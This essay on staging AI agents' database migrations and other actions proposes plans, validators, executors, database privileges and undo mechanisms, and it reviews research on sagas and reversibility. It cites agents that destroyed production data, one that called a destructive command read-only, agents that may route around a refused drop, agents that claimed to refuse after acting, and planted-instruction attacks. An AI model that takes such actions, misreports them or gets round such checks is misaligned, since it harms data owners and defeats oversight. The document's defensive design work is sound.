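On a branch of the blog's database, an agent could run the backfill on real rows, count the mismatches, time the batches and then delete the branch. This can reveal problems that an empty test database can't, such as old posts with no value in "published". It can't show how locks behave under traffic, because the branch has no live traffic, or which servers still run version A. The team can carry over only the migration, because replacing the live database with the branch would lose everything written since the copy. Unless somebody masks the data first, an agent with access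 to the branch can also read customers' data.

A branch doesn't help if the agent can still connect to production. Before the SaaStr loss, Replit ran previews, tests and production on a single database, according to *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026). Tianzhou also gives the command that Fortune's report left out, `npm run db:push`.

Tianzhou, who works for Bytebase, which sells a gateway between agents and databases, proposes six controls. Two matter most for staged work. The agent never receives a production credential, and the gateway parses each SQL statement and rejects DROP, TRUNCATE (which empties a table) and any DELETE without a condition. Parsing the SQL helps because `db:push` doesn't look dangerous until one sees the statements it sends. But the rule against DELETE without a condition doesn't catch `DELETE FROM posts WHERE id >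 0`, which removes every post.

A gate that rejects every DROP also blocks step 6. Tianzhou therefore sends schema changes through a separate route in which "the agent proposes; a human applies". He claims that none of this depends on how the model behaves. That is plausible where the safeguard is a credential the agent doesn't have, but he reports no test of the product.

Prisma plans a similar tool called the Migration Runner. The agent would send a request with a token, and the runner would hold the password, try the migration on a copy of the production database, and take a backup before the real run. Madden called it "coming soon" in July. In September, Prisma still described a trial on a copy as something it could build, and its documentation lists that feature as missing. Madden mentions no approval step, so an agent with a valid token might be able to request a drop as easily as an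 addition.

Atlas concentrates on the decision to apply a change. By default its `schema apply` command waits for a person to check the SQL. Atlas' *Policy as code* (2026) describes three policies that can replace that person:

| Policy | When a person has to approve |
|---|---|
| error-only | the checks report an error or a high-risk change |
| warning-sensitive | the checks report any warning or risk |
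| strict | nearly always |

Another page from Atlas shows an agent trying to drop a column called "legacy_id", which breaks a rule on keeping data. Atlas returns the error to the agent, which corrects its change and resubmits it with "no human in the loop". Letting the agent retry alone is sensible when the error is a missing CONCURRENTLY on an index, but risky after a refused drop, because the agent may find another way to destroy the data that passes the check, such as emptying the column with an UPDATE. Refused destructive changes should therefore go to a person.

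### The fields of a staged plan

None of these products requires an agent to plan the whole sequence, including deployments and waits. The format proposed below combines parts that already exist separately, but the combination has no track record.

| Field | What it records | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| class | the kind of change | Prisma's four classes |
| precondition | what must be true before the step | Prisma's precheck |
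| action | the exact command or deployment | Prisma's compiled SQL |
| check | how to tell that the step worked | Prisma's postcheck |
| undo | how to go back, and what that loses | GitLab's recovery plans for data migrations |
| undo expires | the time or event after which the undo no longer works | PlanetScale's 30-minute limit |
| evidence | what the next step needs to see | GitLab's ignore rule in an earlier release |
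| approver | who has to agree, if anyone | GitLab's database maintainers |

Prisma covers the first four fields for database changes. It has no class for deployments, although four of the nine steps in the plan for "posts" change the program.

The expiry field is needed because most undos eventually stop working. When Prisma moved 83 tables and 74 gigabytes of its data from Amazon to its own hosting service in 2026, it kept a rollback open for a week. A problem found after that would have needed another fix. The undo for "posts" expires at the first members-only post rather than after a fixed time.

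A plan should define "data" more narrowly than Prisma does. A step counts as data only if it fills empty values in the new structure. A step that overwrites or deletes other values is destructive, whatever SQL command it uses.

### The plan for "posts"

The six steps become nine, because steps 5 and 6 each combine actions with different undos.

| Step | Class | Precondition | Undo | Undo expires | Approver |
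|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add "status" | additive | no such column, no long transaction on "posts" | drop it | when B starts | none |
| 2. Deploy B | deployment | "status" exists | deploy A | when C starts | ordinary code review |
| 3. Backfill | data | every server runs B | recompute "status" from "published" | when D starts | none |
| 4. Deploy C | deployment | no mismatched rows | deploy B | when D starts | a person |
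| 5a. Let "published" be empty | widening | every server runs C | restore the constraint | when D adds a post | none |
| 5b. Deploy D | deployment | "published" may be empty | deploy C, recompute "published" | at the first members-only post | ordinary code review |
| 5c. Offer "members" to authors | deployment | every server runs D | withdraw the option | at the first members-only post | a person |
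| 6a. Rename "published" | widening | D everywhere for 7 days, no recent query uses the column | rename it back | when 6b runs | none |
| 6b. Drop the renamed column | destructive | 35 days since the rename without a related error | add it and recompute it from "status" | already incomplete | a person who didn't write the plan |

Once an undo has expired, the team has to reverse the later steps first or accept a loss. For example, the team can still drop "status" after step 2, but it must first replace B with A.

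Steps 1, 3, 5a and 6a could run unattended. Step 6a should run in working hours, so that someone can rename the column back if the change breaks a forgotten program that still uses it. Steps 2 and 5b are program releases that the team would review anyway.

The other three need a person. At step 4, visitors start to see what the backfill wrote. If it published private drafts, the team could return to B within minutes without losing data, but people might already have read the drafts. Step 6b deletes a column.

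Step 5c allows the first members-only post, so requiring approval only before a DROP would be too late. The step is easy to overlook because it contains no SQL and no linter would examine it.

Here is step 6b with all eight fields:

```yaml
step: 6b
class: destructive
precondition:
  - every server still runs version D
  - the column was renamed to "published_old" at least 35 days ago
  - no error since then mentions "published"
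action: ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published_old;
check: the column is gone and the site's error rate is unchanged after 10 minutes
undo: add "published" again and recompute it from "status"
undo_expires: already incomplete, because members-only posts become false
evidence: none needed, as this is the last step
approver: a person who did not write this plan
```

The 35 days are long enough for a monthly report to run once and fail. For a column that nobody can recompute, such as the exact time of publication, the undo would be a saved copy, and the expiry would be the date the team deletes that copy.

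### The validator

A written plan does nothing by itself, as the owner of DataTalks.Club found. The first thing needed to enforce it is a validator, a program that reads the plan before anything runs. It could apply four rules:

1. Each step has one class. A step that both adds and drops something is invalid.
2. The validator works out the class from the SQL. If the agent's label is milder, the stricter class applies.
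3. A statement that the validator can't classify counts as destructive.
4. A destructive step needs a waiting period, a named approver, and an earlier step that moved programs off the old structure.

Rule 1 would reject Prisma's "isAdmin" migration and the five-line script for "posts". It would accept the backfill, which writes only to "status" and only where it is empty.

The validator can't verify that the backfill is correct. An agent that swaps public and draft in the backfill may well make the same mistake in the check, which would then pass. Somebody else should write the check, and the person who approves step 4 could compare the status of 20 posts with what the site shows.

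### The executor and the wait

The executor is the only program with write credentials for production. The agent sends it a plan and reads the results. For each step, the executor tests the precondition, runs the action, runs the check and records all three. If a step fails, the agent can propose a new plan, but it has no connection it could use to run `db push`.

Some preconditions concern servers, which a database check doesn't normally cover. PostgreSQL can help if each version of the program gives its name when it connects:

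```sql
SELECT NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM pg_stat_activity
  WHERE application_name IN ('blog-A', 'blog-B', 'blog-C')
);
```

The query returns true if no old version has an open connection. A team could use it today as the precheck of a raw SQL operation in Prisma, since those accept any query that returns true or false. It would miss an old server that is disconnected at the time, and a connection pooler (a program that shares connections among servers) might hide the names. The deployment system's list of running servers is better evidence if the executor can read it.

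The executor should also track the waiting periods. The seven-day wait before step 6a starts when the last server switches to D, and restarts if an old version reappears. Checks have to finish while the change can still be undone. PlanetScale allows a revert for only 30 minutes, so a check that runs an hour after the change is too late.

Existing tools let a team require approval before the contract step. Prisma applies every pending migration by default, but its `--to` option stops at a named version, so a pipeline can apply the expansion and hold back the drop. A person, not the agent, then has to control that setting. pgroll is a better fit because its commands already separate the two phases. An executor could run `start` and `rollback` whenever the agent asks, but run `complete` only for approved requests. It would have to reject the `--complete` option, which Neon's guide uses to start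 and complete a migration in one command.

A SQL executor protects only against changes made through SQL, and neither the PocketOS nor the DataTalks.Club agent used that route. The team also has to prevent the agent from accessing hosting and Terraform credentials or editing the validator's rules.

### Database privileges

PostgreSQL's permissions can stop an agent from altering a table, but they can't limit it to reversible changes. The right to alter or drop a table belongs to its owner, and an administrator can't grant it separately, so any role that can add the "status" column can also drop "published". An agent that connects directly to production should therefore never own the tables or belong to a role that does.

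Privileges on rows and columns are finer. This gives a role just enough to run the backfill:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, published, status), UPDATE (status)
ON posts TO backfill_agent;
```

If the role has no other privileges, it can't change "published", delete a post or drop anything. It could still write wrong values into "status" or hold locks for too long. Wrong values do little harm before step 4, because visitors don't see "status" yet and the team can recompute it. The team should revoke the privilege before deploying C, because from then on a wrong value could publish a draft.

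To separate adding from dropping, an administrator can use an event trigger, a routine that PostgreSQL runs when somebody changes the schema:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION restrict_drops() RETURNS event_trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF session_user <> 'contract_executor' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Only contract_executor may drop objects';
  END IF;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE EVENT TRIGGER restrict_drops ON sql_drop
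EXECUTE FUNCTION restrict_drops();
```

The executor can then use one login for expansion and another for contraction, and load the second only after approval. The trigger covers dropped columns as well as dropped tables. It doesn't react to DELETE, TRUNCATE or an UPDATE that empties a column, and it can't prevent someone from dropping the entire database, so the expansion login still needs protection. A production version of the trigger should also exempt temporary tables.

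These are ordinary PostgreSQL features, and people have long used separate roles to limit what programs can do. Using them to divide an agent's expand steps from its contract steps is part of the proposal.

### Delay, approvals and wrong labels

The plan for "posts" takes at least 42 days, but authors can use the "members" option from step 5c, perhaps on the first day. All 42 days of waiting come after that, and their main drawback is an unused column that takes up about 10 megabytes. The executor can send step 6b to its approver when the wait ends, which makes the team less likely to forget the last step.

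A stronger objection is that this adds approvals, and people who approve many requests stop reading them. Asking for approval on only three of nine steps helps a little, as does showing the approver what will be lost and which evidence supports the step. Someone in a hurry can still click "approve" without reading, so it is worth having the waiting period and the saved copy, which work even if nobody paid attention.

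Labels will sometimes be wrong or describe a different risk from the one that matters. In an April example, Prisma labelled making a column mandatory as destructive, but its current documentation calls this widening. The new label is right about data loss, because PostgreSQL rejects the change if any value is missing. But it doesn't cover the risk to version A's inserts, so the precondition has to cover that risk.

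A widening change isn't always reversible either, as the failed reverts on PlanetScale show. The validator should therefore require an undo and an expiry for every step, including steps that lose nothing when they run. If it is unsure which class a step belongs to, it should choose the stricter one, because an unnecessary approval takes a few minutes and does much less harm than losing a column.

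A blog with one server and 50 posts doesn't need nine steps and two logins. If its owner adopts only one of these precautions, it should be keeping the production password from the agent.

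## Does the method carry over to agent actions outside a database?

Expand and contract works outside a database if the agent can set up the new state beside the old one, and if nobody acts on the new state before someone has checked it. A settings file can meet both conditions, but a sent email meets neither. Even the migration of "posts" can have an irreversible effect if the backfill publishes a private draft by mistake and visitors read it.

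### Restorable, compensable and final actions

| Kind | What a later action can achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| restorable | bring back the earlier state | an edited settings file with a saved copy |
| compensable | offset the effect, usually at some cost | a payment that the seller refunds |
| final | neither | a message someone has read, a secret someone has disclosed |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for actions that change nothing and another for those that are hard to recover from, for instance because a person has to help. It calls an action restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can already write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The DataTalks.Club case fails the second condition because only AWS could reach the snapshot.

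Of 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 were labelled irreversible and only 31 restorable. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the counts aren't weighted by how often agents use each tool, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

How reversible an action is can also change with time. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of actions on a phone, mentions turning off a garden's watering system remotely. One tap turns it back on, which is enough after an hour but not after two hot weeks, when the plants may have died.

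### Sagas and what they leave behind

Database researchers dealt with compensable actions long before there were agents. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for transactions that run too long to hold their locks until the end. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones that commit separately, and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

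Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to language-model agents. In their main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Suppose the flight home turns out to be full. With invented prices, the saga looks like this:

| Step | Price | Compensating action | Not refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight to Berlin | $700 | cancel it | $150 |
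| 2. Book a hotel in Berlin | $600 | cancel it | $0 |
| 3. Book the train to Cologne | $60 | cancel it | $30 |
| 4. Book a hotel in Cologne | $300 | cancel it | $150 |
| 5. Book the flight home | fails | none needed | $0 |

The system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. Every cancellation succeeds, but the traveller has still paid $330 and has no trip. The seat to Berlin may also cost more on the second attempt.

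Each step committed separately, so other people could see the bookings in the meantime. A colleague might have seen the itinerary and bought a ticket for the same train, and that ticket would not appear in any list of the agent's actions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where the system offsets its own action but an outside consequence of that action survives.

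The same paper describes a more basic problem. If the hotel's server stops responding during step 4, the agent can't tell whether the booking went through. Trying again could book two rooms, and doing nothing could leave a booking that nobody cancels. The agent needs a way to look up the booking, or a request that the hotel will treat as one booking even if it arrives twice.

The order of the steps affects how much damage a failure does. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, which is a reason to leave such actions until last. But the agent should also secure the scarcest booking first, and here that's the flight home, which may be expensive to cancel. If the airline offers a free hold, the agent can reserve the seat, book the rest of the trip, and pay for the flight at the end.

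Chang and Geng tested this on four scheduling puzzles, not on real bookings, with models from early 2025. In one puzzle, friends are on their way to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 pm triples travel times around the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 responded by sending a driver to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent can't compensate for actions it has lost track of, so SagaLLM keeps a permanent log outside the model.

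That failure is a good argument for the log. The evidence for the whole system is weaker, since the paper includes sample schedules and a table of capabilities but no success rates. Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they describe the schedule from OpenAI's o1 model as feasible.

### What an expand phase looks like elsewhere

Replacing a password that programs use to reach a service is probably the closest match to expand and contract. If the service accepts two passwords at once, the team adds the new one, moves each program over, disables the old one, and deletes it after a few weeks without errors. Both passwords work during the changeover, as both columns do on "posts".

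Other actions allow only part of the sequence:

| Action | Preparation | Check before the last step | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| send a message | save a draft | someone reads the text and the list of recipients | what people have read |
| delete an account | disable it | nobody has needed it for a month | the deletion, unless there is a backup |
| move a folder | copy it | the copies match and programs use them | deleting the originals, unless there is a backup |
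| release a feature to everyone | release it to 1% of users | error rates haven't risen | what happened to the 1% |

Disabling an account before deleting it serves the same purpose as renaming "published" before dropping it. Copying is safe only if the copy is independent of the original, unlike the linked test folder in the TechRadar case.

A draft is different because the old and new states never work side by side. It only delays the effect until someone has checked the draft. A limited release doesn't make the action reversible either, but it limits the effect of a mistake. If an agent emails the wrong subscription price to 100 of the blog's 10,000 subscribers, the owner has to apologise to 100 people instead of 10,000.

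Some researchers want to delay all of an agent's outside effects, the way a drafts folder holds email before it is sent. *Cordon* (2026) holds messages and similar effects until the agent's whole transaction has passed its checks, then releases them. It offers full rollback only for local state and leaves anything already released to audit or compensation. *Atomix* (2026) also separates running a tool from making its effects permanent, because compensating later can't unsend an email.

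Holding effects back doesn't work if the agent needs the result of an action to continue. For example, it can't use a hotel's confirmation number until the hotel has received the booking. In such cases the agent has to act for real, and the team needs a compensating action or a person's approval.

### Undo in cloud repair

The best evidence that undo helps agents comes from repairing faulty cloud systems. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that find, diagnose and try to fix faults. Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected part on a stack. If the repair makes the system worse, an undo agent restores the saved states in reverse order.

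STRATUS judges whether a repair made the system worse by using a severity score, computed from the number of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, each with its own weight. It keeps a repair of up to 20 commands only if the score afterwards is no higher than before. If a command has no undo, STRATUS refuses it or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

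Chen and colleagues tested the system with the model GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in emulated cloud systems:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| several attempts, no undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| several attempts, with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

So further attempts barely helped unless the agents first cleaned up after the failed ones. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a rise from three to nine is too large to dismiss easily. The result on a second set of problems is less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18, but in eight problems it took advantage of the fact that restarting the affected programs removed the artificial faults. A restart usually wouldn't fix a real misconfiguration.

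The safety guarantee depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly and on only one agent changing the system at a time. Chen and colleagues concede that exact undo is difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. The agents described earlier did their damage in those areas.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are much better at such work, but they still fail often enough to need an undo. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in *Incident-Arena* (2026), completing 65% of 20 repair tasks, though this score is harder to compare with other results. Common failures included repairs that didn't last and actions the agent had no permission to take.

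### Branches and their edges

Other research gives agents copies of the data, like the database branches in the previous section. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) predicts that agents will try many alternatives at once before settling on one, and proposes redesigning data systems to support this. It is a research vision more than a finished product. *BranchBench* (2026) compares ways of building branches for this kind of work and describes their trade-offs. For instance, a method that creates branches very quickly may slow down when agents change a lot of data in them.

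*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) uses agents to repair data pipelines, the programs that move and transform a company's data. It combines branches of the data with checks that each repair is correct. A follow-up, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), argues that data systems for agents should be built around transactions and presents a self-repairing pipeline.

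In the first paper, Tagliabue and Greco conclude from their prototype that "untrusted AI agents can operate safely on production data". That is too strong, because safety depends on how often a wrong repair passes the checks, and a working prototype shows only that the arrangement is possible. They also work for Bauplan, whose product they used.

A branch also contains only data. If an agent tests a billing program on a branch and the program emails 500 invoices, deleting the branch doesn't recall them. The team has to block the program's access to the email service, or hold the messages back as *Cordon* does.

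*GoEX* (2024) proposed that people check an agent's actions after it has carried them out, with the ability to undo them and limits on the possible damage. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own stored facts. Even fewer works covered undoing an outside effect such as a payment.

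Rolling back only the agent can cause harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context, the text it works from, can always return to an earlier point, while the world can do so only partly. If an agent pays a bill, runs into an error, and restarts from a context saved before the payment, it may well pay the bill again. The record of outside actions therefore has to survive every rollback.

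### Undo commands that remove the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether standard undo commands work, using small files, databases and code repositories made for the purpose. Some failed as soon as a second person had done anything:

| What the agent did | What someone did next | The undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| edited a file | edited another paragraph | restore the saved copy | the second person's edit disappears |
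| created a table | added a row | drop the table | the row disappears |
| saved a change to code in Git | saved another change | go back one change | the second person's change leaves the branch and the agent's stays |

The second case would pass a test that compares only the states before and after, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent started, despite the lost row. The test also needs to check whether anyone has since used or changed the result of the agent's action.

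Some undos failed even when nobody else was involved. Git's usual way of taking back a saved change restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge with another branch. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a rich text editor, the unsaved text was lost in all three.

These tests show that a documented undo needs to be rehearsed under realistic conditions before anyone relies on it. They don't measure how often undo fails in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi picked cases to probe particular claims. In the same tests, a simple guard, which refused to undo if something had changed, preserved the later work every time. A more elaborate method removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and otherwise left the decision to a person.

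The saga has the same weakness. Each booking can be cancelled separately on the first day. A week later, the traveller may have invited ten people to a meeting near the Berlin hotel, and cancelling the booking no longer undoes everything that followed from it.

### Why a reviewer needs the whole plan

Steps that look harmless separately can together have an irreversible result. An agent might read a customer list and then open a web page whose address contains the customers' names. Both steps only read something, but the page's owner now has the names.

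Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard against data leaks. Once an agent has read any data, it needs approval for every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the guard to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule requiring approval only for changes would have paused 18.

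The entire difference comes from treating web pages as a possible leak. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Either rule would require many approvals, though. The guard would have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful ordinary runs. Since these were recordings, nobody knows whether people would have refused the harmful requests or approved them.

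Judging each step alone can also block good plans. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the agent takes a faulty machine out of service and moves its work elsewhere. The severity score rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. A reviewer who sees only the first command would refuse it, and the score would stay at 12.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give a sequence of actions the score of its weakest step. Their software looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and scores it from 0 to 1:

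- An exact inverse scores as high as the author's confidence in it, w.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible action scores 0.

A cancellable booking with full confidence and a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7, so the software blocks it for falling below the 0.80 threshold. Giving a sequence of actions the score of its lowest-scoring step is a sensible way to catch one irreversible action among many reversible ones, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten bookings that each score 0.9 also score 0.9 together, even though the traveller could owe ten cancellation fees.

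Kang and colleagues tested the software with six models on simulated customer service, where a model earns a reward for completing the customer's task. Average reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. For an airline, it rose from 0.29 to 0.47 with a small Llama model, but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with the strongest model. In retail, the strongest model's average reward fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

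The lost reward makes sense if customers often want something that can't be reversed, because an agent that refuses all such requests can't help them. The test doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so it can't show whether they were worth the lost reward. For irreversible actions, asking a person is probably better than refusing outright.

### Can models tell what is reversible?

There is little direct evidence, partly because the designers of these systems avoid relying on the model's judgement. Kang and colleagues write the rules about inverse actions by hand and don't use model-drafted rules until someone approves them. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier looks up each tool in a list and applies fixed rules to the call.

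Their review of that list comes closest to a measurement. One of the two authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. 75 ratings matched the existing list, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. These counts don't measure accuracy, because the list was itself an AI-assisted draft and nobody had an independent set of correct answers. Some ratings differed because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether to count the notification that a change sends to other people.

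At least one was a plain mistake. The AI rated a tool for searching a web page as having no effect, and missed an option that makes the tool write its results to a file. Wisp's agent made a similar error about a command that emptied the database, which it described as a read-only check. In both cases the tool's purpose was harmless, but one of its settings was dangerous.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, reports a different failure in which some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final message would believe that nothing had happened, so the log of what the agent ran is much better evidence. The staged plan's rule that the stricter label wins is also worth keeping for emails and payments.
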